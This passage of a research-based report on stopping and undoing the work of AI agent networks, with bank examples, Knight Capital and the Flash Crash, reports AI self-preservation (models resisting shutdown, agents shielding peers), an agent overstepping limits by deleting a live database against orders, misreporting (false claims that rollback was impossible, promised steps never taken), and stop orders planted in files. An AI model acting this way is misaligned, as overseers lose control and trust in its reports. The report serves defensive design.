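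Thornley's remedy is to train agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent works well for as long as it runs but has no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could extend the game. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each game length, while choosing among the lengths almost at random. Thorstad objects that this reduces performance. If a short game yields one coin and a long one 100, the agent still chooses the short game half the time. The loss might be smaller in an essential service, where a separate program can decide how long the agents run.

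*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with a shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is weak enough that any AI with a worrying capability can leave it, reach the button and switch itself off. An AI that can't reach the button pursues its secondary goal, which is useful work.

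Conitzer acknowledges that proving this works requires strong assumptions. The inner sandbox must let out any AI approaching a dangerous capability, developers must test that AI before building a stronger one, the AI must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop. Perez objects that no engineer can guarantee the developers will stop. A more immediate objection for a hospital, which Conitzer also raises, is that people may come to depend on an AI that eventually reaches the button.

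### What current models do when told to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of math problems and learned partway that its next request would shut it down. It counted as resisting if it answered more problems anyway. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of trials. Perez reports that some models resisted in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

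Clearer instructions helped with some models more than others. A user message asking for compliance cut the resistance rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and also by giving the reason for the shutdown. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from models treating the shutdown as an obstacle to their assigned task.

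Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios without hostile instructions or technical faults. In one scenario, an overloaded hospital is waiting for an AI to summarize patient records, and the risky response is to send the records to an outside service for faster processing. Perez reports a misbehavior rate of 15.8% when the motive was resisting shutdown, one of the lowest rates for any motive, compared with 26.0% when it was saving effort. The 15.8% applies to one type of scenario, so it doesn't mean agents would disobey 16% of stop orders.

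Newer models mostly obey direct orders to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop orders into recorded software tasks and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Each agent could check the order's digital signature before responding. Across three sets of tasks, agents failed to stop in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of tests. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any one set, 11.7%, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

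On two of the three sets, most of the agents that failed to stop issued another task command, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them. On the third set, which came from real developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after a check had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some agents explained that they were nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was running out, it hurried to apply its fix, so a stop order should not sound like a deadline.

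Biyani and colleagues recorded only the agents' immediate responses, and the agents had no chance to stop the order from being sent. All the tasks involved software, so the rates may differ in a bank or hospital.

### When stopping is left to the agent

Agents resisted more often when people left them to decide on or carry out their own restriction. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept monitoring or whether to pass its work to a replacement. Agents resisted in 26.4% of runs overall, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the runs where an agent resisted, the person didn't get the outcome they needed.

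The overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary work. The scenarios deliberately put pressure on the agents, and the count includes behavior that a bank might welcome, such as handing the decision back to a person. The comparisons between scenarios are more useful to a designer:

- Restricting an agent instead of permanently deleting it halved the share of runs in which resistance blocked the outcome, from 24% to 12%.
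- Agents resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when asked to give up access or computing power. Throttling and isolation, the early steps of a graduated response, ask for much the same thing.
- When the agent had to carry out the step itself, 82% of resisting agents blocked it. When the step was already scheduled and would happen by default, fewer than half did.

The last result is a strong reason to make the stop happen unless someone cancels it, and to deny the agent permission to cancel it. An agent's statements are also poor evidence that it has stopped, since in 35% of the cases of resistance the agent promised to take the step and never did.

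Agents may resist interruption for unselfish reasons. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. A hospital could remove this reason to resist by keeping its records outside the agent's memory.

Agents also protect one another. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Yujin Potter and others in which agents protected peers they had been told to shut down. In its own tests, Zhang's team asked agents to shut down related agents, such as their assistants or other copies of the same model. Of the agents that resisted, 70% acted directly to prevent the shutdown instead of only arguing or stalling. If a bank's orchestrator relies on a model, staff should therefore be able to pause each agent without going through it.

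### Obeying the wrong person

An agent that obeys every stop order has the opposite fault. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines, then let twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks, sometimes as attackers. The agent that shut itself down and handed its privileges to an impostor was part of this study. According to Perez, it had judged the impostor's identity mainly by his display name and the tone of the conversation. The study was designed to find weaknesses, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

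A false stop order can be an attack, since a forged message that halts the release agent would delay wages. Biyani and colleagues tested this kind of attack by planting stop orders in files and search results that agents read during their tasks. Agents should treat orders found there as data rather than follow them. The table compares the results with those for stop orders delivered directly in the same set of tasks.

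| Model | Failed to stop when it could check a signature | Failed to stop when it could not | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

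When agents had no signature to check, the models that most readily obeyed direct orders were also the easiest to fool. Some apparent resistance may therefore be reasonable doubt about who is giving the order. Fable 5 ignored 23% of the orders it could not verify and none of those it could. But a signature only helps if the agent checks it. Most of the agents that called an order suspicious were running on Qwen, and few of them checked the signature.

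An ordinary program should therefore authenticate and enforce stop commands. With a digital signature, the supervisor's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the command, and the program checks the code with the matching public key. The command should name the agents it covers, and include the time and a unique number so that nobody can reuse an old command. The agents must not be able to access the secret key.

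Strict checks could also lock out the right person in an emergency, so the proof required should depend on how much harm a false command could do. A short pause does little harm if the fallback works, so pressing a physical button in a locked control room may be proof enough. Restarting agents or transferring their privileges needs stronger proof and a separate command.

### Is resistance the main danger?

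Resistance should arguably come first, because an agent that can prevent people from stopping it removes their remedy for every other fault. Perez argues that two other failures are more ordinary. One is gradual drift into breaking a rule, which Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor is meant to detect. The other is misplaced authority, as when an agent obeys an impostor.

The measured rates mostly support Perez, since the high ones come from contrived tests and the best current models nearly always obey a verified order. Agents can also fail to stop properly without resisting. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) added to, revised or withdrew web-browsing agents' instructions partway through a task, and found that even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. An agent may also stop when told while work it has delegated continues, which is why *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025)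 calls for systems that track tasks passed to other agents.

A low rate of resistance is less reassuring in a large network. If each agent has a 1% chance of ignoring a stop, independently of the others, the chance that at least one ignores it is 3% among three agents and 87% among 200. Agents that share a model may also fail together. Tests could understate the danger if a capable agent behaves well only when it suspects a test. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of this, since telling agents they were being evaluated reduced resistance only from 68% to 60%. More capable models might still conceal resistance, but that possibility doesn't show how common concealment is.

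A bank should therefore expect drift and misplaced authority more often, but still build a stop that works without the agent's consent. That stop also halts agents that have misunderstood an order or doubt that it is genuine. It helps much less with drift, because staff must notice a problem before they use it, and the bank's staff took twelve minutes to notice a faulty list.

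## How can actions be rolled back once other agents have built on them?

After stopping the agents, staff still have to deal with what the agents already did. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that language-model agents typically accept flawed input from one another without questioning it. One agent's error may therefore have spread before the stop, and undoing it also means dealing with the later work that relied on it.

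### What staff can and can't undo

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions by what it takes to undo them. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing and need no undoing. A *reversible* action has an exact inverse. A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but a compensating action, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email, can make the result acceptable. An *irreversible* action has no such remedy, or only one that requires too many resources. The table gives examples of the last three classes.

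| | Bank | Grid | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can erase it | A "cleared" mark on a payment that is still in the queue | Approval of a maintenance outage that has not begun | A bed assignment, before the patient moves |
| Staff can only compensate for it | A payment to the wrong supplier, who can refund it | An order that cut a power plant's output, so the operator had to buy power elsewhere | An excessive opioid dose, which naloxone can counteract |
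| Staff can do neither | A payment that a fraudster has withdrawn in cash | An overload that destroyed a transformer | A harmful dose of a drug that has no antidote |

Zhai and colleagues give each type of action a fixed class, but one payment can pass through all three classes within minutes. The bank can cancel the payment while it is queued or ask an honest recipient to return it, but it can do nothing once a fraudster has withdrawn the money. Zhai and colleagues count a settled financial transaction as irreversible, which is prudent because a refund depends on somebody else's consent. *POLAR* (2026) replaces fixed classes with a graded score that accounts for an action's cost and side effects.

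### Checkpoints and the domino effect

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a program's state. A program that works alone can recover from a fault by loading an earlier checkpoint and repeating the work it did afterward. Recovery is harder when programs exchange messages, because one program's checkpoint may contain the effects of a message that another program has just undone. The first program must then go back to an even earlier checkpoint, which can force other programs to do the same. The computer scientist Brian Randell described this problem in 1975 and called it the *domino effect*.

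For example, the release agent saves its state at 10:00, 10:04 and 10:08, and the liquidity agent saves its state at 10:02 and 10:06. At 10:05 and 10:09, the release agent reports the payments it has sent. At 10:03 and 10:07, the liquidity agent confirms the available funds. At 10:10, a fault corrupts the release agent's state.

1. The release agent returns to 10:08, which undoes its report of 10:09.
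2. The liquidity agent has acted on that report, so it returns to 10:06. This undoes its confirmation of 10:07.
3. The release agent's 10:08 checkpoint includes that confirmation, so it has to return to 10:04. This undoes its report of 10:05.
4. The liquidity agent's 10:06 checkpoint includes that report, so it returns to 10:02, which undoes its confirmation of 10:03.
5. The release agent's 10:04 checkpoint includes that confirmation, so it returns to 10:00.

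The release agent has lost ten minutes of work instead of two, and the liquidity agent, which had no fault, has lost eight.

Programs can prevent this by coordinating their checkpoints, as in a Chandy-Lamport snapshot. They can also log every message, so that a restored program can receive the old messages again and send the same replies, provided it behaves as it did before. Neither method works outside the bank, since other banks will not return to a checkpoint. The usual precaution is to hold each outgoing message until it is certain that the system will never need to return to a point before that message.

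Better records can also limit how much has to be rolled back. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose that an orchestrator record each task's *footprint*, meaning everything the task read or wrote. Staff could then undo a bad entry and the tasks that read it while leaving unrelated tasks running. Mraz and colleagues argue that most current orchestrators track the order of tasks but not the data that passes between them.

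They show the problem this gap causes with a task in which several agents changed connected parts of a program. Running the agents in parallel took about 40% less time than running them one after another, but some agents relied on code that others had changed, and the result failed. A second plan that accounted for these dependencies succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as working in sequence. This was a single coding task with two models, and the full tracking system is still a proposal. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a similar approach that finds the agents that depend on a failed step and rolls back or replans only their work.

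### Sagas and the point of no return

Some actions have no checkpoint to return to. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, a way to split a long database operation into steps that each take effect immediately and have their own compensating action. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the idea to agents. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first steps, in that order, because each step may rely on the ones before it.

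The invented bank could treat a payment as a saga:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the money in the customer's account | Release the reservation |
| 2. Screen the payment and mark it as cleared | Withdraw the mark |
| 3. Move funds to cover it | Move them back |
| 4. Send it to the other bank | None that the bank controls |
| 5. Record it and notify the customer | None needed, because the bank can repeat the step until it succeeds |

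Step 4 is the *point of no return*. If something fails before it, the bank undoes the steps already completed, but after it the bank has to finish the remaining steps, for example by sending the notification again. Designers should therefore put the steps most likely to fail before step 4 and follow it only with steps that are safe to repeat.

Sagas have a serious weakness in an agent network because their steps take effect before the saga finishes, so another agent can act on a result that is later undone. The bank could avoid this with a protocol that makes all the steps final together, but Chang and Geng note that such protocols need more coordination and can leave agents blocked while they wait. Compensating actions can also fail, for example if the customer has closed the account due a refund. The bank therefore needs a list of unfinished compensations and a person responsible for clearing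 it.

### Undoing six minutes of payments

On a quieter day at the invented bank, only 30 payments wait in the release queue, so each one leaves 90 seconds after the screening agent clears it. A faulty sanctions list loads, and six minutes later staff stop all three agents. By then the screening agent has cleared 120 payments, worth £6 million.

| Where the payments are | Number | Value | Remedy |
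|---|---|---|---|
| In the release queue | 30 | £1.5 million | Cancel them |
| In other accounts at the same bank | 50 | £2.5 million | Reverse them |
| Settled finally at other banks | 40 | £2 million | Ask for the money back |

Most of the 120 are probably legitimate, so staff should secure the money before they decide what to undo. A sensible order is:

1. Hold the 30 queued payments. If anyone restarted the release agent by mistake, they would all be gone in 90 seconds.
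2. Block the recipients of the 50 internal payments from spending that money, as far as the bank's terms allow.
3. Screen all 120 payments again with a complete list. Start with the 40 at other banks, where the bank cannot stop a recipient from withdrawing the money, and send a request for each improper payment as soon as staff find it.
4. Cancel the improper payments in the queue and reverse the improper internal ones, dealing with the latest dependent transfer first. If a recipient has passed the money on to a third account at the bank, staff should reverse that transfer before the original payment. Otherwise they may overdraw the recipient's account.
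5. Move back any funds that the liquidity agent set aside for payments that are no longer going out. Doing this earlier could leave too little money for the legitimate ones.
6. Correct the "cleared" marks, and keep a copy of the originals as evidence of which payments relied on the faulty list.

If all 120 payments proved improper, the bank could recover £4 million by correcting its own records, provided the internal recipients had not withdrawn the money. It would have to wait for the other £2 million, which the liquidity agent should treat as spent until it arrives.

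Restoring the whole payment database from a copy made before the fault would be quicker, but it would delete the record of the 40 settled payments without recovering the money. The bank's books would then show £2 million that it no longer had, and the release agent might send the same payments again.

With a five-minute hold before each release, payments would leave six and a half minutes after clearance. All 120 would still be in the queue when staff stopped the agents, so the bank would not have to request any back. However, it would always have another £5 million waiting, and every customer's payment would arrive five minutes later. The hold would also leave a margin of only 30 seconds. If staff took twelve minutes to react, as in the original example, 110 of the 240 affected payments would already have left.

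If staff stopped the release agent five minutes late, the 30 queued payments would go out even if they had already stopped the screening agent. If the split between internal and outside recipients matched that of the earlier payments, the amount to request back would rise from £2 million to about £2.7 million.

### Why a restored agent may act differently

Loading a checkpoint restores an agent's state but doesn't guarantee that the agent will repeat its behavior. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even when developers turn this randomness off, tiny differences in how processors round numbers can change the text.

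In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each of 656 combinations of task, model and recovery method three times, with the models set to choose the most likely output. The three runs all succeeded or all failed in only 75% of combinations. Changes in tool results and timing also contributed to the variation.

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can cause a duplicate payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that sends $500 with a newly generated reference number, then crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It sends the $500 again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. In their test with a simulated bank, this happened in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. None of the 12 widely used agent frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that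 an action would take effect exactly once.

The test was small and used one model. A bank can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program assign the reference number and store it outside the agent's checkpoint. Mraz and colleagues also propose logging every model output and tool response, so that a restored task reuses the recorded results up to the point of failure instead of querying the model again.

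An agent may also reuse a supervisor's approval for a single action if it returns to a checkpoint from just after the approval. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted both attempts at reuse. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

The screening agent's memory also has to match the payment records. If staff restore only the records, the agent's memory may still show a payment as checked, and the agent may clear it again without rechecking it. If they restore only the memory, it may no longer show what the agent has already done, and the agent may do the work twice.

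Zhuang and colleagues used 82 engineering assignments to test a system that saves an agent's files and its *context*, the text the model works from, before each decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint to return to and writes a short note about what went wrong.

| What the system restored | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the agent carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
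| Files and context, with a note about the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Files and note, but not context | 65.9% |
| Context and note, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |

Restoring only part of the state could be worse than restoring nothing. The note also helped a lot, because without it the agent could repeat its mistake. Staff who roll back the screening agent should therefore tell it that the earlier sanctions list was incomplete. These results come from software tasks in a controlled workspace, and the system can't undo anything outside that workspace, such as a request to another service.

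An agent's memory may be stored in several places. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists the session history, long-term memory and temporary data on the server that runs the model. Any of these could bring abandoned work back. Staff need a way to inspect and correct what an agent has stored, a feature that Feng and colleagues suggest regulators could require.

### Undo systems for agents

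SagaLLM was an early research system to put these ideas into practice, but the evidence for it is limited. Chang and Geng tested it on four planning problems, including one in which friends collect passengers and run errands before a wedding. When a traffic alert arrived at 1:00 p.m., the model DeepSeek R1 planned to send a driver to the airport, where he had already arrived at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions to prevent such errors. The paper presents example schedules but no success rates, and the tests did not involve cancelling real bookings. *POLAR* points out that a language model writes SagaLLM's compensating actions, so they can be wrong too.

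*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a concrete test for when to undo an agent's changes. STRATUS repairs failures in cloud computing systems. Some of its agents can only read data, and only one agent at a time may change anything. Before a repair, the system records its state and calculates a severity score from alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. An agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score is worse afterward, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. Otherwise, the changes stay.

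STRATUS can undo its actions only if each one has an inverse, so it blocks or replaces those that don't. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. With GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 repair problems in one set of tests and 9 of 18 in another. On the first set, it solved two problems when it had only one attempt, three when it could retry without undoing the failed attempt, and nine when it could undo and retry, so failed repairs had evidently left the system harder to fix.

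The tests were small and used simulated failures. In eight problems of the second set, STRATUS relied on the fault disappearing when a failed component restarted, which often wouldn't happen in practice. Allowing only one agent to make changes also rules out the parallel work of the invented bank.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work in parallel and handles each action according to its class. An agent booking a trip can reserve a flight, a hotel and a car at once, because Atomix can cancel them later. When the agent sends the confirmation email, Atomix holds it and returns a message that the email is queued. It sends the email only when the whole booking is ready to become final and no earlier conflicting work remains. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and discards the email.

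In a test of 1,000 irreversible sends, Atomix blocked all 500 invalid ones and released all 500 valid ones. On customer service tasks where 30% of tool calls were made to fail, it completed 57% without leaving duplicates or half-finished work. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying did about as well, at 53%, while the other methods completed at most 7%. Atomix's main advantage over checkpoints is therefore that it holds back irreversible actions, which it can do only if someone has classified the actions correctly and every request passes through it.

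*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and finds that the ability to reverse effects outside the system is rarer still. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares newer designs, including Planarian, which records a compensating action for each remote change. All of these designs still depend on how the outside service treats an action it has already accepted.

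### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

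Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The public account comes mainly from what Lemkin and Masad wrote, so some technical details are unclear.

The recovery worked because a usable copy survived. An agent that can delete both a database and its backups can make the loss permanent, so no agent should have both permissions. Staff should also test a restore themselves, because the agent wrongly said it would not work, which could have led Lemkin to give up. This case was fairly easy because the lost data was in one system that Replit controlled. If other agents had used the records to send payments or order drugs, restoring the database would not have reversed those actions.

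### Going back or repairing forward

Where a complete undo is possible, the evidence favors undoing failed actions before trying again. STRATUS solved three times as many problems when it could undo failed repairs before retrying. Zhuang and colleagues had an agent try again from identical copies of 50 runs in which it had got stuck. It finished the task in 30% of cases when it could rewind, compared with 8% when it could only carry on.

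Zhai and colleagues conclude that the best point to return to is just before the earliest conflicting action that has no exact inverse, provided that going further back never reduces the effort of compensation or the amount of wasted work. They tested this rule by changing an agent's instructions partway through simulated tasks such as planning an event. Across 1,008 runs, the rule produced results about as good as starting again, with roughly one-fifteenth as many wasted steps.

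Going forward is better when rolling back would do more damage. If only three of the bank's 120 payments are improper, reversing all 50 internal ones would take money from many people who were entitled to it. Conditions may also have changed since the checkpoint. An electricity schedule from an hour ago may not match current demand, and a patient's earlier drug orders may no longer be safe. The older version can also contain a fault, as when the US trading firm Knight Capital made its losses worse in 2012 by rolling back software. Once an action has passed the point of no return, going forward is the only option.

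Mraz and colleagues list the choice between rollback and repair as an open research question. For the bank, a reasonable default is to roll back changes to records it controls, and to repair the effects with new actions wherever customers or other institutions have already acted. An agent can suggest repairs, but each new payment or refund should pass the same checks as any other action.

### Where the takeover point belongs

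Designers should put a takeover point just before each irreversible step. In the payment saga, that point falls between moving the funds and sending the money. Stopping much earlier interrupts work that staff could have undone anyway, and once the step has happened they can only limit the damage.

The system can hold each payment for a fixed time and send it unless somebody intervenes, so a person doesn't have to approve every one. If staff need seven minutes to step in, as assumed earlier, a five-minute hold would be too short.

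Designers can make the rule easier to follow by reducing the number of irreversible steps and placing the remaining ones late and close together, so that one takeover point covers several of them. They can also change the tools. Zhai and colleagues observe that better planning by an agent cannot unsend an email, whereas a tool with a cancellation function makes some mistakes recoverable. Mraz and colleagues want outside services to accept tentative requests that take effect only after confirmation, as a hotel does when it holds a room.

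The rule fails where waiting can cause irreversible harm. A patient who has stopped breathing can't wait through a seven-minute hold, and equipment that protects a power line may have to disconnect it in a fraction of a second. In such cases, people have to decide in advance by setting the limits within which the system may act on its own.

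## Where should takeover points sit in a bank?

A takeover point belongs just before an irreversible step, and in a bank that step often comes well before a trade or payment officially ends.

### When a trade or payment becomes irreversible

A trade starts with a decision to buy or sell. A program turns the decision into orders, checks them against the firm's limits and sends them to an exchange. There they wait in the *order book*, a list of offers, until a matching offer arrives. The match, called *execution*, creates a binding contract. *Settlement*, when the shares and the money change hands, follows one business day later in the US and usually two in Europe.

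The firm can cancel an order until it executes, which may be only milliseconds after the firm sends it. After that, the firm can sell the shares it bought by mistake, but only at the market price, and a large sale pushes that price down. It can also ask the exchange to cancel an obviously mistaken trade, but the exchange decides. The day or two before settlement is therefore little help in undoing a mistake.

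For payments, the timing of a takeover point depends on the payment system. Bacs, which carries most UK wages, takes three working days, so a bank can usually withdraw a faulty file soon after sending it. Faster Payments normally delivers money within seconds, and the sender cannot cancel a payment. In CHAPS, the system for large payments, the Bank of England moves the money between the banks' accounts and the payment is immediately final.

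UK law normally gives banks until the end of the next business day to deliver a payment, and since October 2024 it has allowed them up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The invented bank could therefore hold payments for a few minutes without missing the legal deadline, though customers used to instant payments would notice the delay.

In both businesses, the last dependable place for a takeover point is the gateway, the program through which orders or payments leave the firm.

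### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a fault at its gateway. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

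The gateway was a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of SMARS's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once a customer's order was complete, and it did not retest the function. On the eighth server, the switch now started Power Peg, which would keep sending orders indefinitely.

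The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders that Knight had received before the market opened. Over 45 minutes, SMARS turned them into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

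When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

One attempted repair made things worse. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which restored a version containing the fault while the servers were still connected to the market. Incoming orders still carried the switch, so the orders started Power Peg on those servers too.

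Knight lacked four takeover points:

- **Before the market opened.** Someone with the authority to keep SMARS disconnected needed to receive the error messages as an alert. That person would have had up to 89 minutes.
- **Where orders left SMARS.** A simple program could have compared the orders going out with those coming in. Another part of Knight's system had already registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS.
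- **At the firm's financial limit.** No limit for the whole firm could block orders automatically. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Even a limit of $200 million would have stopped SMARS after about 80 seconds.
- **In the response plan.** Staff needed an instruction to disconnect first and diagnose later.

The automatic limit is a stronger safeguard than a second check of the installation because it works even when nobody knows the cause of a fault. The SEC concluded that a second check could have prevented the event, but the next fault might have a different cause.

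Knight had already had a more general warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Its compliance review similarly confirmed that existing controls worked but did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

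SMARS was conventional software. An agent built on a language model typically takes seconds per step, so it could not trade this fast by itself, but it could give a bad instruction to a program that can.

### A five-second pause in the Flash Crash

The fault at Knight was in one firm's software, but the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 involved algorithms at many firms reacting to one another. US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

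FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the official findings about a large fund that was using an algorithm to sell E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the fund sold about 35,000 contracts. Together, the investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. Fast-trading firms passed contracts back and forth, at one point trading 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

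At 2:45:28 the exchange's Stop Logic software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The software checks for chains of automatic sales in which each sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on stopping the original seller.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause brought buyers back by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. This was a single event, and prices might have recovered without the pause.

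The pause also covered only the futures. At about 2:45 buyers began to disappear from the market for individual shares, and some shares traded for as little as a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones, a threshold they chose after the event. CME asked for standards set in advance, so that traders would know which trades would stand. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) now requires trading venues to have a policy for cancelling both orders and completed trades.

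The Flash Crash is reasonable evidence that a short automatic stop can steady interacting trading algorithms, but weaker evidence that one would work for payments. The pause in trading worked by letting new buyers in. No equivalent group would arrive to correct the hypothetical bank's three agents, so a five-second pause would only delay their next payment. The pause would have to last long enough for a person to find the fault.

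### When traders see a halt coming

A longer and more predictable halt can have the opposite effect. On January 4, 2016, China introduced *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading across a whole market when prices move too far. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. Falling prices triggered both halts on the first day. On January 7, the first halt came within about 15 minutes of the opening, and prices reached the 7% limit a minute or two after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the system that night.

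After a 5% fall, anyone who wanted to sell knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day, so they had a reason to sell immediately. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. More recently, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a breaker makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold and more likely to reach it.

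The evidence from real markets is mixed. Chinese prices were already under pressure, partly because a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end, so the breakers may have worsened the fall without causing it. US breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market never reached the next threshold after a halt. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed trading. The first two US thresholds are 7% and 13%, so after a halt prices could fall much further than in China before reaching the next threshold.

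A bank could create a magnet effect among its customers. If customers learned that the bank would stop all outgoing payments once withdrawals reached a certain total, they would have a reason to withdraw before then, and their AI agents could do so within seconds. Slowing large withdrawals while letting wages and small payments through would probably cause less of a rush than a complete stop. If a complete stop is unavoidable, the bank should say when payments will resume.

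### What the trading rules require

The SEC adopted a rule against failures like Knight's, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, nearly two years before Knight failed. It requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or duplication. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure, but because of a drafting error it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

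EU requirements are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. This function cannot undo executed trades. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so they can cancel selectively. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), says firms do not have to connect all their systems to a single button.

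Other parts of the regulation would have helped Knight more. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it automatically until a designated person turns it back on. Firms must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and have a fallback for managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. Monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds. At Knight's average rate, SMARS would have made about 7,400 trades in that time, so an alert can't replace an automatic block.

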